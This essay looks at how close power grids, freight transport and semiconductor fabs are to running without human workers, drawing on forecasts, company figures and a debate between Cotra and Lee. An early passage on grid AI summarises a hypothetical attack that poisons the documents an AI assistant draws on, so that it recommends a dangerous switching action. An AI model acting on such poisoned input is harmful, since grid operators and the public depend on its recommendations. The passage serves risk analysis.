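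The difficulty of fully auditing an AI is a good reason not to give a language model free access to a transmission grid. Nobody can fully audit a human dispatcher either, but the same model might run in many control rooms and make the same mistake in all of them. The auditing problem is a much weaker objection to an AI that can only pick from a short list of actions that conventional software has already checked.

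A utility may not know when its AI has changed. The standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for their critical systems and track changes to it. But as the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out, a vendor can update a model in a way that changes the tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. The utility might then be running a system that behaves differently from the one it tested.

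Language models also invent things. At the panel that Khuhro describes, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that they make up types of grid data and sometimes write database queries in the wrong language. GridMind takes every number from a tested engineering program. This should prevent invented voltages, but the model could still run the wrong study or use old data.

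Emergencies are difficult because there are so few to learn from. A program that runs every five minutes runs about 105,000 times a year, whereas the western area that CAISO oversees had six energy emergency alerts at the highest level in 2025 and eleven in 2024. Simulation can supply more examples, perhaps a billion a day if Brookhaven's project succeeds. But it can only produce the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to model, and the Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe.

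Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Choi and colleagues kept a human operator in the final decision partly because their assistant "is not legally accountable". This does more to assign blame than to ensure that the operator is really deciding. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack that corrupts the documents a grid company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching action, and a tired operator with little time accepts it, so having a human in the loop doesn't prevent the failure. The utility and the vendor may then be unsure which of them is responsible for fixing the problem.

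### Repairs, fuel and construction

Most of the work of running an electricity system happens outside the control room. The United States has roughly 10,000 power dispatchers and more than 100,000 people who install and repair power lines, not counting the people who maintain power stations. Even perfect dispatch software would leave nearly all of those jobs in place.

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, the software would keep dispatching whichever power plants still ran. Coal plants would run out of fuel once they had burned their stockpiles, and gas plants depend on wells and pipeline compressors that also need maintenance. Storms would bring down lines that nobody repaired, leaving the software with fewer ways to route power. Solar panels and batteries would last longest because they need no fuel and have few moving parts. An economy designed to run without people would probably build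 a lot of them, though how fast it could build them depends mainly on its factories.

China's State Grid is trying to automate some of the physical work. Li reported in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, citing unnamed sources, that the company plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. The budget is 6.8 billion yuan (about US$1 billion in Yang's conversion for the *South China Morning Post*), including 1 billion yuan for research and training.

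| Robot | Number | Budget | Average cost each | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion yuan | 300,000 yuan | Inspecting substations, lines and mountain terrain |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion yuan | 600,000 yuan | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion yuan | 5 million yuan | Working on live lines |

Average costs calculated from Li's totals suggest that robots are much closer to paying for themselves in inspection than in repair. A four-legged robot costs about 300,000 yuan, the same as employing a human inspector for a year. A humanoid costs as much as employing an inspector for nearly 17 years. Industry executives told Li that a robot makes economic sense at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, about twice the price of a four-legged robot.

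State Grid's targets are harder to believe. Li reports that robot "penetration" in key regions should reach 30% in 2026 and pass 80% in 2027, but doesn't explain what the percentages measure. China has roughly 100,000 substations, so 5,000 inspection robots would be one for every twenty, even if none were used on power lines. The whole robot budget is also less than 1% of State Grid's planned average annual investment between 2026 and 2030. These purchases alone won't achieve the "mostly autonomous operations" that China's utilities hope for by 2030.

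Robots that work on live power lines still need human help. BriefGlance's *Robots on the High Wire* (2026) describes a job in Ningdong, China, in which a robotic arm installed a bird-scaring device on a 110-kilovolt line while the current was on, so no worker had to go near the wire. But a truck had lifted the arm into place, and a team watched from the ground. The robot makes the work much safer, but the job still takes a crew, and fitting a small device to an intact line is much easier than rebuilding a line after a storm.

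Power stations need a wider range of repairs than power lines do, such as replacing leaking boiler tubes or taking a turbine apart. Inspection robots can find some faults earlier, but people still have to fix them. Building new lines and power stations is even further from automation. Brookhaven's model might shorten the studies that come before construction, but it wouldn't automate the construction itself.

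### How close are the milestones?

**AI advises.** Some control rooms have reached this milestone, most clearly in California's outage reviews. Other grid operators will probably follow, since advice requires no rule changes and ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) already recommends machine learning for this purpose. The first sign that the advice is good, and not just fast, would be a grid operator publishing how often its staff overrule the AI and how many problems the AI misses.

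**AI dispatches, and people can override it.** Texas passed this stage with conventional software. The evidence for systems that learn comes from a county-level pilot and some groups of batteries. AI could spread quickly through local networks like these, where mistakes do limited damage. Replacing a transmission grid's dispatch program with AI would bring less benefit, because the existing program already works well and uses mathematics that engineers can check.

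AI is more likely to take over the dispatcher's job of checking that answer. A grid operator like PJM might first let software approve routine cases and call a person only for unusual ones, which could plausibly happen within a few years. Removing the person altogether would require NERC to change its rules on certified operators, and it would have to propose those changes publicly long before any control room could run without people.

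**AI operates and repairs the system.** No large grid is close to this. The best evidence that it could happen is that inspection robots are now cheap enough to buy in thousands. However, a crew still stands underneath when a robot works on a live line, which is the best evidence against it. The first sign of progress would be a robot doing routine live-line jobs with nobody on site, and the next would be robots repairing storm damage on unfamiliar lines.

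The evidence from electricity therefore gives some support to both Cotra and Lee. State Grid is buying robots before they can do the whole job, much as Cotra expects companies to do when they see automation coming. But an order for 500 humanoids, at 5 million yuan each, is not yet the rapid rise that would change Lee's mind.

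## Could goods be moved without people?

Software now stacks containers in some ports and drives ore trucks in some mines and about 4,000 taxis in the United States. But people still load, fasten, inspect, unload and repair at almost every stop, and no freight route runs from mine to customer without them. Driving has changed fastest in the last few years, and it has a long record of forecasts that can be compared with what happened.

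### One washing machine

The steel in a washing machine made in eastern China and sold in Fort Worth, Texas, may have started as iron ore in the Pilbara, a mining region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks there in 2008 and later took the drivers off its ore trains, which staff monitor from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Mining companies worldwide now run thousands of driverless trucks. Mines suit these trucks because the owner can keep people off the haul roads.

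People still run most of the diggers, load the explosives and mend the trucks, and these jobs are scattered across different places. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee points out that if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

The finished washing machine goes into a container and onto a ship, perhaps at Qingdao, where one terminal has moved containers with automated cranes and vehicles since 2017. Another terminal, at Long Beach, California, stacks containers automatically, but people operate the cranes that unload the ship, and dockworkers undo the rods and locks that hold the containers together on deck. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

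At the port of Houston, a labour contract restricts automation more than the technology does. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their union then won a contract that forbids fully automated equipment until September 2030. Employers can still introduce machines that people help to operate, with job guarantees. The West Coast union has accepted automation in its contracts since 2008, so Long Beach may use the fully automated cranes that Houston's contract forbids.

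There is less to gain from removing a ship's crew than from removing a truck's driver. A ship carrying 10,000 containers might have a crew of 25, or one person for every 400 containers, while a truck needs a driver for each one. The crew also maintain the engines at sea, where nobody else can reach them. The best-known attempt at a crewless cargo ship is the *Yara Birkeland*, a small electric vessel that the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara announced in 2017 and hoped to run autonomously by 2020. It entered service in 2022 with a crew. As of 2025, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to bring in mandatory rules on autonomous ships in 2032.

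Customs software scores the risk of each container, and American officers examine only a few percent of them, though they can open any container regardless of its score.

Warehouses have more robots than any other part of the supply chain. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, when it had about 1.5 million employees. Most of these robots carry shelves or packages across a flat floor, which is much easier than picking one item out of a crowded bin. That year, Amazon introduced a robot with a sense of touch and said it could handle about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses. It can't handle a washing machine, which two people will probably carry up the customer's stairs and connect before taking the old one away.

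Freight as a whole has not reached Cotra's adequacy milestone. If every person stopped work, ore might keep moving through the Pilbara until the trucks needed repairs, but the container would stay locked to the deck at Long Beach. A freight chain delivers nothing if any one step stops, so impressive figures for a single step are weak evidence of how close the whole chain is to adequacy.

### Driverless taxis

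The best data on driverless vehicles come from taxis. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also hoped to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

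*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures Waymo had to report to California's regulator for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, but 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Miles rose 18% while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into areas it planned to open. Either way, the distance driven now overstates how much useful work the cars do.

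Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times that quarter, about once every 200 miles, or 73 times an hour. They mostly help the software interpret confusing scenes, and the software stays in control of the car. If each request took five minutes, an average of only six people would be busy at any moment. Many more people clean, charge and repair the cars.

But the number of requests for help per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate stays flat, a fleet five times larger will need about five times as much help. A steady fall in the rate would be better evidence than fleet size that the software needs less human help.

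Average staffing also understates what a fleet needs on its worst days. When a power cut hit much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights that the requests backed up, and some cars blocked the streets. A fleet that needs six people on a normal afternoon may need hundreds when something else in the city fails.

The safety record is good. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting even minor contact. That is 6 per million miles, down from about 10 the quarter before. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would have expected from human drivers in the same cities. Because such crashes are rare, the margin of error is wide, from about 40% to 99% fewer.

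### Driverless trucks

Trucks are several years behind. Aurora, the leading American developer, started driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company still did not plan to remove drivers (TTNews, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Aurora believed its software could drive alone, but the decision was not Aurora's alone to make. Aurora has since bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired a contractor to fit them with its equipment.

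Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Its revenue had doubled to $2 million a quarter, against a loss of $270 million. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June. They had passed 100,000 the previous October (Aurora, *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025), so the company was adding roughly 450,000 miles a year, about as many as four or five ordinary long-haul trucks drive.

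Aurora (2026) reports that its system caused no collisions in this driving. That is welcome but weak evidence of safety. American trucks have roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, and some of those are someone else's fault. At that rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one crash in 440,000 miles. Aurora's trucks also probably had an observer on board for most of that distance.

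Even on a highway run, people connect the trailer, inspect the truck and refuel it besides driving. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes the company's first supervised tests of its self-driving system at refuelling stops and weigh stations. Federal rules also rely on a driver to set up warning triangles behind a stopped truck, so Aurora needed a waiver in 2025 to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

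### Why the approved conditions widen slowly

Every driverless system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its developer, and often a regulator, has approved it to work. A domain might include particular streets or highways, speeds up to a limit, and daylight or night, but exclude snow. Developers start with a narrow domain and widen it as they gather evidence of safety, which takes time because the worst accidents are rare.

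If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a system exactly as dangerous has an *e*^(−*rn*) chance of driving *n* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*r*. At the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, this distance is roughly 275 million miles, as researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it covers this distance in less than a year and a half. Aurora would need about 600 years at its pace up to June, or about 14 years with 200 trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year.

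Developers therefore rely on simulations and on less serious crashes, which are common enough to count. But this evidence only partly applies when vehicles start driving in new places or conditions. A hundred million miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence about how a system will handle ice in Chicago, and a system that can manage rain and roadworks separately may fail when it meets both at night.

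Aurora extends its driverless trucking one route at a time. According to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it first ran trucks with people on board between Dallas and Laredo, a route of more than 400 miles, before trying to show that the system could drive it alone. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025, then reduced the number because it needed trucks for this testing and for the launch of its new hardware. By the summer it had ten driverless routes across the southern United States, according to Aurora (2026).

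Legal approval can lag further behind. In August 2026, California issued Aurora and its rival Kodiak the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued days earlier to repeal the rules. Aurora must first test in California with drivers on board, regardless of its record in Texas.

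The range of roads where driverless cars operate can also shrink. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, then stopped them for more than two months in 2026. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. All the cars run the same software, so such a mistake can appear across the fleet, though an update can also correct it in every car.

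Robotaxi service areas have recently grown much faster than driverless truck routes. In August, California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, up from five in its previous filing. In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It was already operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Waymo took years to launch in its first city, but not in its fifteenth. Although its cars still only drive, this is some evidence for Cotra's view that a more general system will spread faster than a specialised one.

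### What people forecast ten years ago

| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | A son then aged 11 would never need a driving licence | Urmson now runs Aurora, which started driverless freight runs in 2025 |
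| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla started a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |

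Brin's forecast was about three years too early, if one suburban service counts as fulfilling it. Zimmer's was far worse, because it needed the technology to work and spread almost everywhere in the same five years. A forecaster can be roughly right about when the first working system will arrive and still be decades off about when the technology will do most of the work.

Rare situations caused much of the delay. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting errors a hundredfold. Each time failures become ten times rarer, engineers need about ten times as much driving to find the same number of them, unless simulation or better learning reduces the amount needed.

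Accidents and financial pressure also held back driverless vehicles. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its driverless-car unit two years later. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. According to Paxton, many driverless-truck startups also failed in the early 2020s.

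This history supports Lee up to about 2020 and is harder to interpret after that. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026. The expert panel's median forecast is that driverless cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, which would require their share to double every year from late 2024. The superforecasters' forecast of 8%, reported on the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger's blog, would require growth of about 75% a year. Waymo's California rides grew 50% in the year to September, which is too slow for either forecast, so both now depend on growth in new cities.

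### Why the lunch robots didn't spread

Lee draws a similar lesson from Starship's delivery robots, which needed no technological breakthrough. Lee's best guess is that the robots spread slowly because Starship had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, people still had to maintain them, and the margins were too thin to pay for rapid growth.

The company's later figures mostly support this. Starship announced its millionth delivery in January 2021, its six-millionth by February 2024 and its nine-millionth by October 2025. The pace barely rose, from about 1.6 million deliveries a year in the first period to 1.8 million in the second. By then it had 2,700 robots, each making about two deliveries a day. At a few dollars a delivery, it would be hard to cover the repairs on even a cheap robot. The figures can't show how much repair costs held the business back and how much weak demand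 did, since many of the robots work on university campuses that empty every summer.

A robot fleet can grow quickly on investors' money, long before customers pay for it. Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats, went from about 100 sidewalk robots to 2,000 during 2025, at a heavy loss. Serve's growth and Waymo's empty miles suggest that Lee, who is watching the number of humanoid robots, should also watch how much work they do.

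### Who decides what moves

Deciding where goods should go doesn't require robots, and companies handed much of this work to software years ago. UPS plans its American drivers' routes with a program called Orion, which chooses the order of the day's stops. Drivers can depart from that order when they have information the program lacks, such as that a loading dock is blocked every morning.

Amazon's retail managers once forecast demand and ordered stock themselves. In the 2010s the company moved these decisions to software and discouraged managers from overruling it, an effort its staff called "hands off the wheel". Walmart has also automated some of its bargaining with suppliers. In a 2021 pilot, its chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached deals with 64% of them, within limits that Walmart's buyers had set.

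Managers who overrule forecasting software often make its forecasts less accurate. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average, but the gains came mainly from large changes, which managers tended to make when they had real news, such as a cancelled promotion. Small changes often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast helped much less often than lowering it, probably because managers were too optimistic about sales.

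A company could therefore do better by letting people overrule its software only when they have a substantial reason. Software may already plan routine orders better than people can, as it already plays chess better. The large changes people make to its plans are harder to automate, because they depend on information the software never received. AI that reads contracts, emails and the news could supply some of that information.

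Some decisions also require more than a better forecast. In March 2020, as the pandemic emptied shop shelves, Amazon told outside sellers that for several weeks its warehouses would accept only household staples, medical supplies and other urgently needed goods. Ordering software could have predicted the demand for soap and for televisions, but Amazon's managers decided which should get warehouse space.

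## Could computer chips be made without people?

Machines already carry out nearly every production step in a modern chip factory, or fab, and software assigns each wafer to its next machine. People install and repair the machines, work out why chips are failing and improve the process. Samsung reportedly wants unstaffed fabs by 2030, though it doesn't expect to use robots for the remaining manual jobs until 2028. Even an unstaffed fab would depend on many other factories that still had workers.

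### From quartz to chip

Chips start as quartz. Refiners turn it into extremely pure silicon, melt the silicon in a crucible and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they slice into wafers less than a millimetre thick. The crucible has to be very pure too, and most of the quartz used to make crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

The fab then builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. One machine deposits a thin film, and another covers it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines a circuit pattern onto the wafer. Developing fluid washes away the photoresist that the light has hit, and an etching machine removes the film under the gaps. For some layers, other machines fire atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. A leading-edge chip goes through dozens of these cycles, with more than a thousand steps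 in all, and takes about three months to make.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has such a short wavelength that air and glass absorb it. The machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a map of the physical supply chain behind AI, a laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

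Once the layers are complete, test machines check each chip electrically. Packaging machines then attach the working chips to a base, connect them and seal them in protective material, as Festo's *Semiconductor manufacturing training solutions* describes. AI processors also need stacks of memory chips mounted beside them.

With so many steps, tiny error rates matter. If each of 1,000 steps ruined just 0.1% of the chips, only 37% would survive (0.999^1000). Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would raise that to 90%. Engineers call the surviving share the yield, and they spend much of their time trying to increase it.

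### What the people do

Robots hanging from tracks carry the wafers around the fab, partly because people shed particles that ruin chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, schedules its machines with software that includes AI. It also uses machine learning to find defects and failing equipment, and to estimate wafer measurements without measuring every wafer.

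Maintenance is much less automated. Technicians have to open the machines, clean out residue, replace worn parts and check that the machines still work to specification. People also bring in spare parts and look after the building's gas, water and power systems. Installing a new EUV machine takes specialists months.

AI could do a lot of the work of diagnosing faults and changing processes without needing a robot. In *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a fab engineer gives the example of chips that switch on at the wrong voltage. That points to the step that makes a thin insulating layer in each transistor, and so to one or two machines. The engineers for those machines then search the sensor readings and maintenance history for the cause. An engineer who wants to change a process needs approval to run trial wafers, then reviews the results and needs approval again before applying the change to every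 wafer.

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 "professionals", a group that includes its engineers. In electricity, power-line repairers outnumber dispatchers by about ten to one, so AI that could do only mental work would affect a much larger share of the jobs at a chip company than at a utility. During 2025, the number of technicians at TSMC still grew by 2% and the number of professionals by 10%, while revenue grew by 32%.

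Samsung's chip division has more than 70,000 employees, and SK hynix, South Korea's other big memory maker, has more than 30,000. Intel had about 109,000 at the end of 2024, before making large cuts. These totals are weak evidence about automation, because they include many people who design or sell chips. Kiel University's *Getting Started* puts the workforce of a single fab at 2,000 to 3,000 people. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* forecasts about 7,500 jobs from four new fab projects in Arizona, or just under 1,900 each.

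A labour dispute at Samsung gives a better idea of how much a fab needs its people. On April 23, 2026, many workers skipped the overnight shift after a protest over pay. Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026) cites union figures that memory production fell by 18% during that shift and foundry production (making chips to other companies' designs) fell by 58%. According to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026), the figures measure how many wafers moved through the fabs, and the drop on one foundry line was 74%.

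This is about as close as anyone has come to Cotra's thought experiment of stopping everybody from working. But it lasted only eight hours, some people stayed at their posts, and the union had an interest in reporting large numbers. Foundry lines may have suffered more than memory lines because they switch between many products (TSMC made 12,682 different ones in 2025), while memory lines make a few products in huge quantities. More of the foundry staff may also have walked out.

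A longer absence would do more damage. One engineer cited by TrendForce warned that machines would gradually go out of service and disrupt the rest of the line. When the union planned an 18-day strike for May, Samsung began feeding fewer wafers into its lines beforehand, because wafers left half-processed have to be scrapped and cost $20,000 each, as Fortune (2026) reported. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production* expected that restarting and stabilising the lines after the strike would take another two to three weeks, even with all the experienced staff back at work. So a memory fab can keep most of its output when many of its workers are absent for one night, but probably not when they are absent for a month.

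### What AI has changed so far

AI has most clearly helped with the work done before chip manufacturing starts. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the system for its own AI chips, though other researchers disputed whether it beat existing design software.

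Lithography also requires a huge amount of calculation, because light blurs at such small scales and engineers have to distort the pattern on the mask in advance so that the shapes print correctly. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that moving these calculations to its graphics chips had made them roughly 40 to 60 times faster, and that generative AI then doubled the speed. Most of the improvement therefore came from better hardware and conventional software rather than AI.

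The best published figure for work inside the fab comes from SK hynix. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), Do Seung-yong, the company's head of digital transformation, says AI has more than halved the time taken by jobs such as servicing machines and analysing defects. That is a big saving if it holds across the fab, but Do described the AI as helping engineers to decide, so the figure is mainly evidence that each engineer can get more done. Samsung's system monitors production in real time and can already keep the plasma in its machines uniform by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*.

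### Plans for fabs without people

Companies use "autonomous" to mean very different things. In March 2026 Samsung announced that all its plants, including those that make phones and appliances, would become "AI autonomous factories" by 2030. Financial News (2026) explained this as actively applying AI across all manufacturing processes, which a fully staffed factory could also do. Press reports about Samsung's chip business describe a more radical goal of fabs with no human labour, also by 2030.

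이 (2026) reports in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* that Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team to reduce the remaining manual work. It plans to choose outside robot makers by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. In *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, Wang (2026) expects the team to begin with preventive maintenance, which is routine servicing to prevent breakdowns.

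That leaves about two years between the first robots and a fab with nobody in it. Samsung might run part of a fab without staff by 2030, but removing everyone from all its fabs by then looks very unlikely. The driverless vehicle companies also expected to get from working prototypes to full deployment in a few years.

SK hynix is promising less. Its "autonomous fab", also due by 2030, would combine AI that helps to run the factory, smarter robots and transport, and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the fab in which engineers can test changes without stopping production). SK Telecom, a sister company, finished a trial of the digital twin for SK hynix's fabs in 2025 and plans to phase it into commercial use, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. Do justified the autonomous fab by saying that new fabs take too long to build, so SK hynix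 also has to get more out of its existing ones (The Korea Times (2026)).

*Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three rival chipmakers are working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs. This suggests they are serious about using such robots, since they would hardly bother with a standard if they expected to use only a few.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, reports that since April 2026 two of its four-legged robots have walked about 900 kilometres through the service level beneath a fab in Singapore and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, or roughly 200 per robot per day. They completed 99% of their missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). In early 2027 the company will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot. One purpose of the tests is to find out which jobs in a fab a humanoid could do,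 so it is unlikely to service etching machines soon. As on China's power grid, robots have become useful for inspection well before repair.

TSMC's annual report describes its digital programme as a way to "empower employees", for example with wearable devices that let engineers help colleagues remotely. Such devices could matter more than the humanoids. If an AI could see what a technician sees and explain each step, a fab might need far fewer experts but still need many people to do the manual work. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee said an economy of people following an AI's instructions could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves.

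### If every chip worker vanished

Lee also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit and not in any textbook.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still around, because automating their work is profitable. She added that AI may become general enough not to need this training, and could instead learn by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

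Lee wasn't sure that automation would be so profitable. It would save salaries, but he doubted a fab would run much faster without people, since he assumed most routine tasks were already automated. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. The shortage of workers is an obstacle to that. AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) cites a projection that the American industry will need 115,000 more workers by 2030 and may fail to fill 67,000 of those jobs.

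The dispute at Samsung suggests another motive for automation. The union estimated that its 18-day strike would cost 20 to 30 trillion won (roughly $14 billion to $20 billion), which would pay for many robots. In *釜底抽薪！对工会妥协奖金之后，三星押注2030年实现AI无人工厂*, 许 interprets Samsung's automation drive as an attempt to take away the union's bargaining power after the company had to compromise on bonuses. Samsung also has other reasons to automate.

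Much of what chip workers know is also secret rather than tacit. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company could train an AI on them at any time. Many are probably trivial, since only 3,858, or 0.6%, won the company's annual award. TSMC bases its employee training on the assumption that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from courses. These figures are a common rule of thumb in corporate training, not a measurement, but they suggest that TSMC wouldn't expect anyone to run a fab from its documents alone.

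Some of the experience is physical. Wilson's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* describes engineers at a Toronto AI chip design company sniffing a faulty circuit board, because different components smell different when they burn. They were testing boards in a lab rather than working in a fab, where everyone wears a mask. A robot could carry a gas sensor, but somebody would first have to realise that the smell was worth recording.

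TSMC's fabs abroad are the best test of whether this knowledge can be transferred. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it delayed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. Production began in late 2024, and a few months later TSMC's chief executive said that yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. The company now plans six advanced fabs in Arizona as part of a $165 billion investment in the United States, according to Manufacturing Dive.

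The knowledge therefore took years to transfer, not decades. This supports Cotra's first reply, since she also expects AI to learn while the experts are still there to teach it. But the American trainees already had hands, eyes and engineering degrees. The Arizona case is also hardly any evidence about Lee's scenario, in which no experts are left to teach.

Intel's history is more relevant to learning by trial and error, and less encouraging. For decades Intel has followed a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab reproduces an existing one down to details that nobody has shown to matter, because engineers can't be sure which details do. In the 2010s, Intel took about three years longer than planned to bring its 10-nanometre process to volume production, even though it had all its experts, machines and records throughout.

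Trial and error is also slow in a fab. An experiment that goes through the whole process takes about three months, so even a brilliant AI could run only about 40 in a row in ten years. Running many experiments side by side and testing single steps in days would help a great deal, but some faults appear only when steps interact.

Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, tested a small part of chipmaking in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They had engineers and algorithms compete to develop an etching process on a simulated machine at the lowest cost. The engineers did better early on, when the task was to find roughly the right settings, and the algorithms did better at the fine adjustments near the end. Letting engineers start and algorithms finish halved the cost compared with engineers alone. The algorithms had no prior information about chipmaking, whereas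 today's models have been trained on textbooks about it, so they would probably need much less help at the start.

Cotra's first reply is therefore the stronger one for now. Lee partly accepts it, since he allows that some AI may already have the necessary information by the time other AIs need it. They still disagree about whether chipmakers will have taught AI nearly everything within ten years or only the parts that pay best.

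### The factories behind the fab

Even if Samsung managed to run a fab without people, the fab would still depend on workers at other companies to supply it. Globaia divides the AI supply chain into 109 parts and marks 32 of them as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and it relies on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. Four other companies make most of the remaining chipmaking equipment. Japanese firms dominate the photoresist market, and one Japanese firm, Ajinomoto, makes the insulating film inside the packages of most advanced processors.

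These suppliers have less reason to automate than a fab does. A fab repeats the same steps on thousands of wafers a day, so an expensive robot that does one job well can pay for itself. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and skilled people assemble each one from more than 100,000 parts. Its own suppliers may make just a handful of some components. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raised this problem, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would solve it. She compared them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on a wide range of text.

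Suppose that each of the 32 chokepoints has a 95% chance of running without people by a certain date. If these chances are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If the same robot can learn all the jobs, the chances are closely linked, and the combined figure could be almost as high as 95%. Lee expects instead that specialised machines will leave people the last few percent of the work at each site. Each supplier would then have to automate its own remaining tasks, and the combined chance would be closer to 19%.

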